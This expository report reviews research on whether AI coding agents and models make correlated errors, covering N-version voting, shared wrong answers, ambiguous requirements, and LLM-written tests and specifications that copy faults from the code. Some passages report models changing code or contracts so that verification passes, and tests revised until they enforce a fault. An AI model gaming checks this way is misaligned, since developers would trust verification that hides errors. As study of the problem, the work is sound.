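Language models have made N-version experiments easier to run, because a researcher can generate dozens of programs from one specification without recruiting dozens of programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the 1986 launch interceptor specification and repeated Knight and Leveson's test of independence on the resulting programs.

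### The 1986 task given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues ran 23 models across five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification word for word, fifteen inputs with correct outputs, and a function for the limited-precision comparisons that the specification requires.

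As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, twelve produced no usable program, five produced one that crashed immediately and four produced one that gave wrong answers. Shape of Code points out that the agents could not repair a rejected program. The 48 accepted programs then ran on the same million random inputs, with a new reference program in Python as the standard for correct output.

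| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected under independence | about 127 | about 115 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |

The agents' programs were better on average, and more than half of them never failed. Coincident failures were less than four times the expected number, compared with about ten times in 1986, but this statistic counts an input once no matter how many programs fail on it. On 419 of the 429 inputs, 18 programs failed together, which follows from the voting results below.

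A better comparison is how often a second program fails on an input where the first has failed. For two programs chosen at random, the published counts give about 15% for the agents' programs, compared with 1.8% for the students' programs in 1986. Comparing two programs would therefore have exposed about 85% of one program's failures for the agents and 98% for the students. The 85% is inflated by one very poor Python program that failed on 10,469 inputs, nearly always alone. Without that program, the figure is about 70%.

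The students' failures came from 45 different faults. The agents made fewer mistakes, but one mistake recurred in more than a third of the accepted programs, in all three languages and under several agent systems. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and related models as possible reasons. They ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, so another round might give different counts.

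### A wrong idea about circles

Three of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To decide this, a program can find the smallest circle that contains all three points and compare its radius with the given one. For two of these conditions, many of the agents' programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points.

The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle is larger than 90 degrees. Otherwise the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circle through all three points is bigger. Take the points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 1). A circle with its centre at (3, 0) and a radius of 3 contains all of them. The radius of the circle through all three is the product of the sides divided by four times the area:

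(6 × √10 × √10) / (4 × 3) = 5

If the given radius is 4, the points fit, but a program with this fault concludes that they do not.

The condition in the specification is whether a circle can contain the points, and the wording can't be read as requiring the circle to pass through them. The mistake comes from a misconception about geometry, as did the failure in 1986 to consider the case of three points on a line.

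The only fault that Ron and colleagues trace to an ambiguity concerns angles. Two other conditions ask whether the angle formed by three points differs from a straight line by more than a given amount ε. In radians, where a straight line is π, the condition is

angle < π − ε or angle > π + ε

A program can measure the angle on the inside of the bend or on the outside. An inside angle of θ is an outside angle of 2π − θ, so the choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can with six significant digits. For example, if the limit for the inside angle, π − ε, is 0.5 and the angle is 0.499998, the angle is below the limit and the condition is true. The outside angle is then 5.783187 and its limit is 5.783185, but both round to 5.78319, so the condition is false. The reference program measures the inside angle, while programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the outside one. The specification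 allows either choice, and neither comes from a misunderstanding.

The paper's abstract links many of the shared failures to places where the specification is "particularly hard or ambiguous", but the counts make it possible to separate difficulty from ambiguity. Rust programs failed only on the two conditions with the circle fault, and they failed together on the same 419 inputs as the Pascal and Python programs. That leaves ten of the 429 inputs for all other faults, so ambiguity can explain at most those ten. Clearer wording would settle the angle question but would have done little to prevent the circle fault.

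### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, using a majority vote within each group. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

The remaining failures can be traced to programs that failed together. Of the 17,296 groups, 5,452 failed at least once. If 18 programs share the 419 failures, 5,406 groups contain at least two of those programs. The other 46 groups contain a different pair of programs, which failed together on the other ten inputs.

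Apart from those 46, a group of three fails on all 419 inputs if at least two of its members belong to the 18, and on none otherwise. This happens 31% of the time, so a group fails on about 131 of the 419 inputs on average. Adding programs helps slowly. With five, the 18 hold a majority 27% of the time. If all 48 voted, the other 30 would win. If more than half of the programs had shared the fault, a larger vote would have made failure more likely, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

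Much of the improvement in the average comes from outvoting the one very poor program, which accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures per program. Among the other 47 programs, the average is about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a group of three. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group failed on only 419. Voting therefore protects well against one bad program, but much less well against the fault that many programs share.

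Choosing a good model would have helped more than voting. None of the eleven accepted Codex programs failed, although nobody could have known that before the experiment.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

One task cannot show how typical such results are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems from programming contests. Each model wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages and three kinds of prompt, about 200,000 programs in total. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of about 21 edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what the problem allows.

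To measure overlap, they compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, and the failures fall at random, the expected number of shared failures is

E = F₁F₂ / T

The overlap score is the difference between the observed number and E, divided by the standard deviation

s = √( F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)) )

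For example, if two programs each fail four of ten tests, E is 1.6 and s is 0.8. If they fail the same four, the score is (4 − 1.6)/0.8, or 3. If the programs failed independently, the expected score would be 0.

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The researchers conclude that failures overlap more on edge cases, but the two averages are not on the same scale. The highest possible score for T tests is √(T − 1), which is 3 for ten ordinary tests and about 4.47 for 21 edge cases. As a share of the maximum, the average rose only from 68% to about 76%. The formula also assumes that all tests are equally hard. They are not, so some overlap would appear even if no two programs contained the same mistake.

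The researchers then calculated how much of the possible benefit of voting remained. They counted a program, or a group with majority voting, as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, is

(reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability with voting if failures were independent − average reliability of one program)

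Average reliability across the problems was 0.88 for a single program and 0.91 for a vote among five. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised reliability to about 0.95, so it achieved 44% of the possible gain.

| How the versions arose | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
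| One programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. With three versions, each of the twelve models gained more when its program was combined with other models' programs than with more of its own. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions or step-by-step reasoning. A developer who asks one model to "try a different approach" is therefore unlikely to get a second program that is very independent of the first.

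Results depended heavily on which models were paired. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap score of any pair, 0.80, and groups of five drawn from them achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. But as with the Codex programs, voting did not beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

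Most of the twelve models were small or old by late 2026, including Claude 3 Haiku and several with 16 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers left out the largest systems, partly because of the cost, and excluded problems that earlier models nearly always or nearly never solved. Current models would probably solve many more of the selected problems, and the study cannot show whether their remaining errors would overlap as much.

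### One fault behind many patterns of failure

Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs from fifteen of the problems. In one problem, a program has to use the arrangement of values on a grid to work out which ones are connected. They found 34 partly correct programs for this problem, which failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values lay. Two models wrote half of the 34 programs.

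Here the same mistake made programs fail on different inputs, whereas Brilliant, Knight and Leveson had found different mistakes that made programs fail on the same inputs. Two programs can therefore share a fault even when their overlap score is low. Comparing their outputs would then expose the fault, because on many inputs only one of them would be wrong.

In other problems the programs failed in the same way on the same tests, often because they were too slow or used too much memory. For example, many programs repeated a step K times instead of using a short formula, and ran out of time when K was large. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault. Such failures count towards the overlap, but they have little to do with misunderstanding what the user wants. Checking programs against a specification that defines only the correct result would not catch them, because a slow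 program still computes the right answer eventually.

### When models choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest way to measure how often models give the same wrong answer, rather than just fail on the same input. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

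This agreement rate corresponds to a in the earlier example of 100 clauses, the probability that two authors who misread a clause misread it in the same way. If a is 0.6, about 26% of the code's misreadings also appear in the specification, instead of 43%. The agreement rate for real requirements could be higher or lower, because a vague sentence may have one tempting misreading or several, rather than the wrong answers supplied by a multiple-choice question.

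In a more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) reports that models also often converge on the same incorrect solution in programming.

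Choosing models from different companies helped only modestly. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by two percentage points in the smaller collection and seven in the larger. Accuracy mattered more in the smaller collection, where more accurate pairs of models chose the same wrong answer more often, even if they came from different companies.

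Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, with stronger models failing less like the others. This may be because the two studies measure different things, since one counts shared wrong answers and the other counts shared failed tests. It may also be because the code study compared strong models mostly with weaker ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) supports this second explanation. It measured how closely errors were correlated between models that judge which of two answers is better, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between different Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and one with freely downloadable weights.

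If the same holds for code, two top models from rival companies may be little more independent than two models from one company. A less capable model paired with a top one would make more mistakes, but fewer that both models share. Nobody has yet measured this in programs written by current models.

### How models fill gaps in a requirement

The contest problems in Nogueira and colleagues' study had precise descriptions and one correct behaviour each. Like the 1986 experiment, the study is therefore evidence about misconceptions, not about whether models misread an unclear sentence in the same way. Both misconceptions and unclear descriptions cause failures in practice. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examined benchmark tasks that many models failed. Sometimes the models had mistaken the task for a different kind of problem or mishandled edge cases. In one difficult benchmark, many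 failures arose because the description allowed more than one choice and the tests accepted only one.

The most direct evidence comes from *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026), which asked three models to solve each task ten times. One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests require the largest whole number. Ten programs that agreed in this way would suggest that the description was clear, even though all ten would be wrong.

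Richter and Papadakis counted how often all ten programs written from one description behaved identically and wrongly. With the original descriptions of 378 beginners' Python tasks, this happened on 10–11% of the tasks. With versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, it happened on 23–55%, depending on the model and the type of change. On harder contest problems, the share was 18–32% with the original descriptions, and vaguer ones did not increase it. The contest descriptions included sample inputs and outputs, which partly made up for the missing details.

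Asking a model more times makes another reading more likely to appear, but if the model would choose that reading only 1% of the time, about 300 attempts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Making 300 attempts at each of the 378 tasks would cost roughly $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one attempt at each.

Clarifying questions have the same weakness if a model asks them only when its programs behave differently. In a simulation, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs for a task behaved differently, and another model that knew the intended program answered. On the ambiguous tasks, this raised the success rate from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% with the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, the model never asked, because all its programs behaved in the same wrong way. Some of the questions it did ask missed the actual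 error. If two programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists, even if both programs do the wrong thing with every other list.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, stress the opposite effect, that ambiguity makes programs diverge. They rewrote each of 1,304 tasks in four ambiguous ways and compared which tests the resulting programs passed. On tasks from one benchmark, the share of GPT-4's program pairs with different test results rose from 14% to 28%. On tasks from another benchmark, the share for pairs of programs from different models rose from 51% to 57%.

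The two studies are compatible. Richter and Papadakis also found that vaguer descriptions made programs disagree more on average, nearly three times as much for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an average can rise while many tasks show no disagreement at all. Even with ambiguous wording, 72% of GPT-4's pairs passed and failed exactly the same tests. And most of the disagreement between models was there before the rewriting, so it is a poor guide to which descriptions are ambiguous. (The models that Yang and colleagues tested date from 2023 to early 2025.)

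Both studies count a program as wrong if it does not do the original task, and in some cases no reader could have worked out what that task was. One of Yang and colleagues' rewritten tasks asks for "the product of the digits" of a number, although the original wanted only the odd digits. For 3526, the original answer is 15, but almost anyone would multiply all four digits and get 180. Two people would therefore make the same mistake, just as two models would. Neither study compared models with human programmers, so they do not show that models are more prone to these shared errors than people are.

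A developer could instead ask a model whether a requirement is ambiguous. When Yang and colleagues tried this, Claude 3.5 recognised nearly all the ambiguous descriptions, but it flagged almost every description, and only about half of those it flagged were really ambiguous. Developers could easily ignore warnings that appear so often. The model also rarely identified the exact phrase at fault.

Onagh and Nayebi tested a template that made people fill the gaps before the model could. The experiment shows how often one model's guesses went wrong in the same places, but not whether different models guess alike, because all participants used the same model. Some of the 33 hidden tests checked rules that must hold for every valid result, and programs submitted without the template failed these tests 93% of the time. At that rate, Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies that two programs written separately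 would both fail a given test of this kind at least 86% of the time on average.

Participants who had to write down such rules failed the same tests 31% of the time. Failures from unsupported assumptions fell from 58% to 24%. However, only one person's program passed all 33 tests, and the overall reduction in failures was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors and for the number of comparisons. A reduction is still plausible, because a rule in the prompt leaves less for the model to fill in. Participants also had to pass on what they had written, and on average 40% of the items in the longer specifications never reached the model.

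People without a template also overestimated their programs' success on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points, while those who had spelled out the rules underestimated theirs by about as much. The second group seems to have realized how many ways there were to get the requirement wrong by writing it out more fully.

### Asking a second model for the specification

These studies compared programs or answers with each other. None checked a program against a separately written specification, so applying their results to specifications requires some care.

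A specification should do better than another program at catching the circle fault. The specification's writer could follow the original sentence closely and define "the points do not fit" to mean that every centre is farther than the given radius from at least one of the three points. This definition contains no method for finding a circle, so it gives the writer no reason to think of the one through all three points. For (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 1) with a radius of 4, the centre (3, 0) shows that the points fit. A verifier would therefore reject any of the 18 programs, even though they agree with each other. The advantage disappears if the writer defines the condition by a formula for the radius, because the formula may be wrong.

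When the requirement has gaps, a specification has no such advantage. If one model writes the code, another writes the specification, and both take "the product of the digits" to mean all the digits, the program will pass verification even if that reading is wrong. The voting results suggest that it is better to have a different model write the specification than the same one, but they do not show what proportion of misreadings a second model would catch. The 0.44 and 0.24 measure how much voting among programs gained on clearly described problems.

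A second model might also help simply because it is more capable. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which has models from other developers review one model's work, notes that its design does not separate a reviewer's independence from its capability. The same problem affects any comparison in which a stronger model writes the specification. An experiment could separate independence from capability by giving equally accurate models requirements with known gaps and counting how often the models fill a gap in the same wrong way in both the specification and the code.

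For now, the more dependable use of a second specification is to look for differences. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a task that compares two words but does not specify what should happen if the second is empty. Most of the formal specifications that a model wrote by way of one language required the answer "true" in that case, while most of those it wrote by way of another required "false". The specifications largely agreed within each language, so more attempts in either one would have made its reading look certain. The difference between the languages exposed the gap as a question the user could answer.

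## Specifications and tests that copy the faults of the code

A specification or test can expose a misunderstanding of the requirements only if its author did not take the same misunderstanding from the code. Language models are often given the code before they write tests for it. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 20 methods for generating test oracles with language models. Of these, 75% include the program in the prompt, 30% include a specification, and 20% include documentation. If the program is wrong, the model may copy the error into the test.

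### Formal specifications for faulty programs

Wang and colleagues measured how often models do this when they write formal specifications. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming contest problems, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each problem's description together with one program, and the prompt didn't indicate whether the program was correct. The model wrote a contract in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that the program met it. The researchers switched off the models' thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, so the results may understate what these models can do.

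A specification should reject an incorrect program. Any specification that accepts the shop's faulty till, which gives the discount at 65, is either misled by the code or weak. A specification that rejects the till can also be wrong, such as one that starts the discount above 70. The table gives an example of each category for the till and shows how many specifications in each category the models wrote for the 903 incorrect programs.

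| Category | Example for the faulty till | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (fails verification) | Discount exactly when age is over 65 | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong (fails verification) | Discount exactly when age is over 70 | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled (passes) | Discount exactly when age is 65 or over | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak (passes) | Everyone over 65 gets the discount | 6 | 35 | 33 |
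| Unclassified (fails verification) | | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | | 176 | 413 | 390 |

Each model wrote a usable, faithful specification for about a quarter of the incorrect programs. GPT-5.5 did barely better than the others on this measure, although it made far fewer syntax errors. The faulty program passed 33 of the 727 syntactically valid specifications from GPT-5.5, 69 of the 513 from DeepSeek-v4-pro and 83 of the 490 from GPT-5.4-mini. More of these specifications were misled than weak, although DeepSeek-v4-pro's were almost evenly split.

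A pass was still some evidence that a program was correct. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the incorrect ones passed. If half of all programs are correct, a pass raises the chance that a program is correct from 50% to 87%, since 25.2/(25.2 + 3.7) is 0.87. The chance rises to 67% with DeepSeek-v4-pro's specifications and to 61% with GPT-5.4-mini's.

These averages combine very different results for programs with and without loops. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, about a third of the faulty programs without loops passed (63 of 193), but only 20 of the 710 with loops did. Few of the correct programs with loops passed either (14 of 393), because proofs about loops are hard, so the lower pass rate doesn't necessarily mean the model was more careful with loops.

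To sort the specifications automatically, the researchers turned them into run-time checks and ran each faulty program on up to 40 of the contest's tests, giving priority to tests the program failed. They counted a specification as correct if it failed verification and its checks rejected more than 40% of the wrong answers. They also labelled 150 specifications by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.51 and 0.57, or about 0.7 without the unclassified cases.

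The rule for correct specifications does not require them to accept right answers, so an overly strict specification can count as correct. The split between misled and weak specifications is also uncertain. A program that provably meets a specification should violate it in a test only if the input violates the precondition, so running the faulty program reveals little about whether the specification is misled or weak. But the hand labels also included more misled specifications than weak ones (48 against 27), so the finding that misled ones are more common probably holds.

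GPT-5.5's 303 unclassified specifications matter more, because if all of them were faithful, its success rate would be 60% instead of 26%. The model tended to write complex specifications with its own definitions, which the run-time checks often could not handle. The true rate is probably in between, since the researchers labelled 50 of the model's specifications by hand and judged 15 correct, while the automatic method found only seven.

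### Why a copied specification is easier to prove

An example from Wang and colleagues shows why a specification that mirrors the code has an advantage. The problem defines a rhombus of order 1 as a single grid cell, and each later order as the previous rhombus plus every cell that shares a side with it. The first four orders have 1, 5, 13 and 25 cells. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1 for order n.

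When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it specified that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1. Frama-C proved this immediately, because the program contains the same formula. When the model also saw the problem's description, it followed the definition there and specified the count step by step:

r(1) = 1

r(n) = r(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2

This is arguably the better specification, because a reader can compare it directly with the description. But the verifier now has to show that the two formulas agree for every n, which takes a proof by induction. If r(n − 1) = 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1, then

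r(n) = 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1) + 1

A person can do this in a line, but Frama-C's automatic provers could not, so a correct program failed verification.

Suppose the programmer had written 2n(n + 1) + 1, which gives 5 cells for order 1. A specification copied from the code would contain the same formula, so the program would pass at once. The specification based on the description would fail, just as it did for the correct program. Someone who keeps only the specifications that verify would keep the copy in both cases and discard the description-based one, which could have exposed the fault. Rewarding a model for successful verification during training would favour copying for the same reason.

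The same tendency appears across the 500 correct programs. When the models saw only the code, 22.7% of their specifications verified, compared with 18.5% when they also saw the description and 9.3% when they saw the description and only the function's signature (its name, inputs and result type). Because all these programs were correct, copying the code did no harm, and the rates measure how easy the specifications were to prove.

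A model can also make verification easier by changing what it was supposed to verify. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, asked models to complete the specifications of 303 C functions so that the verifier VeriFast would accept them. VeriFast accepted about 31% of the results. In about 9% of cases the model had changed what the code did, and in about 8% it had changed what the contract required. The study did not use faulty programs, so it does not show whether such changes would hide faults.

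### Reasoning from the requirement first

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce copying with a method called RULER. The model first works out the precondition and postcondition from the description alone, then sees the code and writes the full specification. In the refined version of the method, the model revises the specification for up to three rounds using Frama-C's messages. After each round, a language model acting as judge decides whether to continue. The judge may stop even if verification has failed, because a faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification.

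The table adds up the results for the three models. A specification for a correct program succeeds if the program passes, and one for an incorrect program succeeds if it falls into the correct category.

| Method | Successes on correct programs (of 1,500) | Successes on incorrect programs (of 2,709) | Successes as a share of valid specifications for incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 277 | 676 | 39% |
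| Requirement first | 248 | 680 | 40% |
| Requirement first, then refinement | 364 | 799 | 36% |

Starting from the requirement made almost no difference by itself. Refinement raised the success rate on incorrect programs from 25% to 29%, but the last column shows that the gain came from the models writing many more specifications with valid syntax. A slightly smaller share of those were faithful, so refinement improved the models' ACSL syntax without making them better at following the requirement.

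Part of the problem is that when the verifier, Frama-C, cannot prove a clause, its message looks much the same whether the clause is hard to prove, the clause is wrong, or the program is wrong. Revising the specification until it passes is reasonable if the program is correct, but if the program is faulty, this can move the specification towards the faulty code. The judge is supposed to stop this, but it has to recognise that the specification is already right. GPT-5.5 had the most correct specifications after the first round of revision and fewer after later rounds, so further revision replaced some correct specifications with incorrect ones.

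AutoSpec, an older method originally designed for successful verification, did slightly worse than the basic prompt and succeeded on about 21% of the incorrect programs.

### Asking for a verdict instead of a specification

The researchers also compared formal specifications with HoarePrompt, a 2025 method that borrows ideas from verification without producing a proof. A model describes in ordinary language what is true at each point in the program, then judges whether the program meets the requirement.

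They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of incorrect programs rejected. Guessing scores 50%. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt scored 91% with GPT-5.5, 77% with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 70% with GPT-5.4-mini. The published scores for formal specifications with the basic prompt are 20–26%. These scores are far below guessing because the researchers counted rejecting an incorrect program as an error unless the specification was faithful.

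A user who only wants to know whether to trust a program would count every rejection of an incorrect program as a success. By this measure, the formal specifications score 61% with GPT-5.5, 54% with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 53% with GPT-5.4-mini over all 1,403 programs. HoarePrompt still scores clearly higher, though on a smaller set of programs.

Most of the gap comes from correct programs that failed verification. A successful proof was also weaker evidence of correctness than approval by HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5, which accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of incorrect ones. If a program had a 50% chance of being correct, HoarePrompt's approval would raise that to 93%, while a successful proof would raise it to 87%. The proofs could be no more reliable than the specifications, which the same models had written.

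### Tests that expect the wrong result

Researchers had already found the same problem in tests. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed models some Java code, a test and a correct assertion (a statement of the expected result), and asked whether the assertion was correct. The models recognised correct assertions less often when the code contained a fault. With the most context, GPT-4o-mini recognised 60% of them when the code was correct and 47% when it was faulty. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers added later, fell further, from 92% to 65%. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did not change the pattern.

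Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had eleven models write tests for 470 short Python tasks, varying what the prompt contained. They counted how many tests expected the right result and how many of the faulty programs these correct tests exposed. The table gives averages over three collections of tasks.

| Prompt contained | Tests that expected the right result | Faulty programs exposed |
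|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72% | 69% |
| Description and correct code | 74% | 78% |
| Description and faulty code | 47% | 63% |
| Correct code only | 62% | 64% |
| Faulty code only | 47% | 42% |

Once a model had seen faulty code, adding the description did not increase the share of tests that expected the right result, though the correct tests did expose more faults. Correct code helped a little, but someone who is testing a program does not know whether its code is correct. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend giving a model only the description when the code may be wrong. (All eleven models are old by now, and most were small.)

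They also found that, on average, a model's own faulty code misled it only about half as much as faulty code from elsewhere. This average is weak evidence, and little reassurance for developers who have one model write everything, because the results varied so much between models. Some apparently wrote much better tests from faulty code than from correct code.

Tests that copy a fault can also make it harder to fix. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied 145 past changes to three widely used Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They inserted small faults that the libraries' own tests missed and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to test the changed code. Between 8% and 17% of its tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and would fail once somebody corrected it. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault.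 In SciPy, for example, one fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

Test-writing tools usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code. This rule discards every test that reveals a fault and keeps those that enforce it. Depending on the library, 11–29% of the passing tests enforced the fault. Similarly, selecting specifications that the code can be verified against favours those that copy the code.

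Charoosaei and colleagues followed these tests through up to 49 later changes to the libraries, and 83–91% still enforced their fault at the end. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code for other reasons. The faults were artificial and the model was small, so the exact rates may not apply to real mistakes or better models.

### When models remember the intended behaviour

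The tests that models write do not always match the code they are shown. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) slightly changed the behaviour of public contest programs and asked eight models to write tests from the changed code alone. About 20% of the 119,163 tests failed on that code, and 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program, which the models had not seen in that session.

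One program counts the distinct strings in a list. The researchers changed it to ignore the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten distinct strings and expected the answer 10, although the changed program returned 9.

Haroon and colleagues treat such tests as mistakes because they regard the changed code as the new intended behaviour. But if the change had been a fault, the same tests would have exposed it. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the models relied on programs they had seen in training. The models could also have inferred the original purpose from names and structure in the remaining code.

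These tests would have revealed far more faults than those of Charoosaei and colleagues, probably in part because the two studies handled failing tests differently. In Charoosaei and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 could revise its tests until they passed on the faulty code, whereas Haroon and colleagues asked for repairs only when a test would not compile. Another likely reason is that the contest programs were familiar to the model. Familiarity would not help with an unusual requirement and might do harm. For example, a model trained on many discounts for people aged "65 or over" could write a test that requires a discount at 65, even for a till that correctly follows the owner's stricter rule.

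### What hiding the code gains and costs

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether hiding the code from a model helps it write tests that detect faults. The study used faulty programs that models had written for tasks in three benchmarks, excluding programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. Five models then wrote tests for these tasks. When a model worked in a new session from only the task description, its tests detected about 25% of the faults. When the faulty program was already in the conversation, as if the model had just written it, its tests detected about 14%.

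Adding the code to the description in a new session similarly reduced detection, by 9 to 18 percentage points. When the code was shown, adding the description raised detection by only about 2 points on average. Having the model summarise the code first, reason step by step or check its own tests did not help. Hiding the code worked better even when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer.

The tests covered almost the same share of the code's lines whether or not the model had seen the code, so coverage does not explain the difference. Tests written from the description often triggered the fault less frequently than tests written with the code visible, but when they did trigger it, they were more likely to expect the right result. Seeing the code thus seems to help a model choose inputs that trigger faults but to make its expected results worse. This fits the 1990 study of run-time checks,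 in which people who had read the program wrote most of the successful checks.

A tester could try to get both benefits by having one model choose inputs after reading the code and another work out the expected results from the requirement alone. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, and it would still leave shared misreadings of the requirement. In the 2026 experiment, about three-quarters of the faults went undetected even when the code was hidden.

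Hiding the code does more harm when a model has to write a formal specification. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models that saw only the description and the signature succeeded half as often as those that also saw the code, and for correct programs with loops, only 5 of their 1,179 specifications passed verification. One reason is that a proof about a loop usually needs a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time the loop repeats. An invariant refers to the program's variables, so nobody can write a suitable one without knowing the code. Wang and colleagues tried hiding the code only with correct programs, so they did not measure how many specifications it would keep from copying faults in the code.

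Only the contract must be kept independent of the code, however. If the contract is correct and cannot be changed, an invariant copied from a faulty program can make the proof fail, but it cannot make the program pass, because the verifier must prove the invariant and then derive the postcondition from it. One model could therefore write the contract from the description and signature, and another could read the code and add invariants without being able to edit the contract. RULER also starts from the requirement, but its later stage can rewrite the contract after the model has seen the code.

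The second model would also have to be barred from adding axioms, which a verifier accepts without proof. The axioms GPT-5.5 used to define the rhombus were true, but contradictory axioms would let any program pass.

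## Accepting code because it agrees with the same model's tests or contracts

Hiding the code from a model while it writes tests or a contract prevents it from copying the code, but it may still misread the requirement the same way it did when writing the code. Several methods nevertheless accept a program because it agrees with tests or a contract from the same model. How well these methods work depends on the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

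### Why agreement can be good evidence

A property is often much simpler than the program it checks. It can leave out the method of calculation, as Rosenblum's check on a square root does, so a mistake in the method is unlikely to reappear in the property.

Random mistakes also rarely match. Suppose a model's program gives a wrong number on a certain input 10% of the time, the model's test expects a wrong number 10% of the time, and each mistake is equally likely to produce any of 100 wrong numbers. The program and the test are both right 81% of the time and agree on a wrong number 0.01% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01). When they agree, the answer is wrong about once in 8,100 cases.

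Now suppose that the model also misreads 2% of requirements, in the same way for both the program and the test. The two agree as often as before, but the agreed answer is wrong in about 1 in 50 cases. Nearly all of those errors come from misreadings, and more tests from the same model would not remove them.

### How CodeT chooses a program

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, used agreement to choose among many programs for the same task. Their method has four steps.

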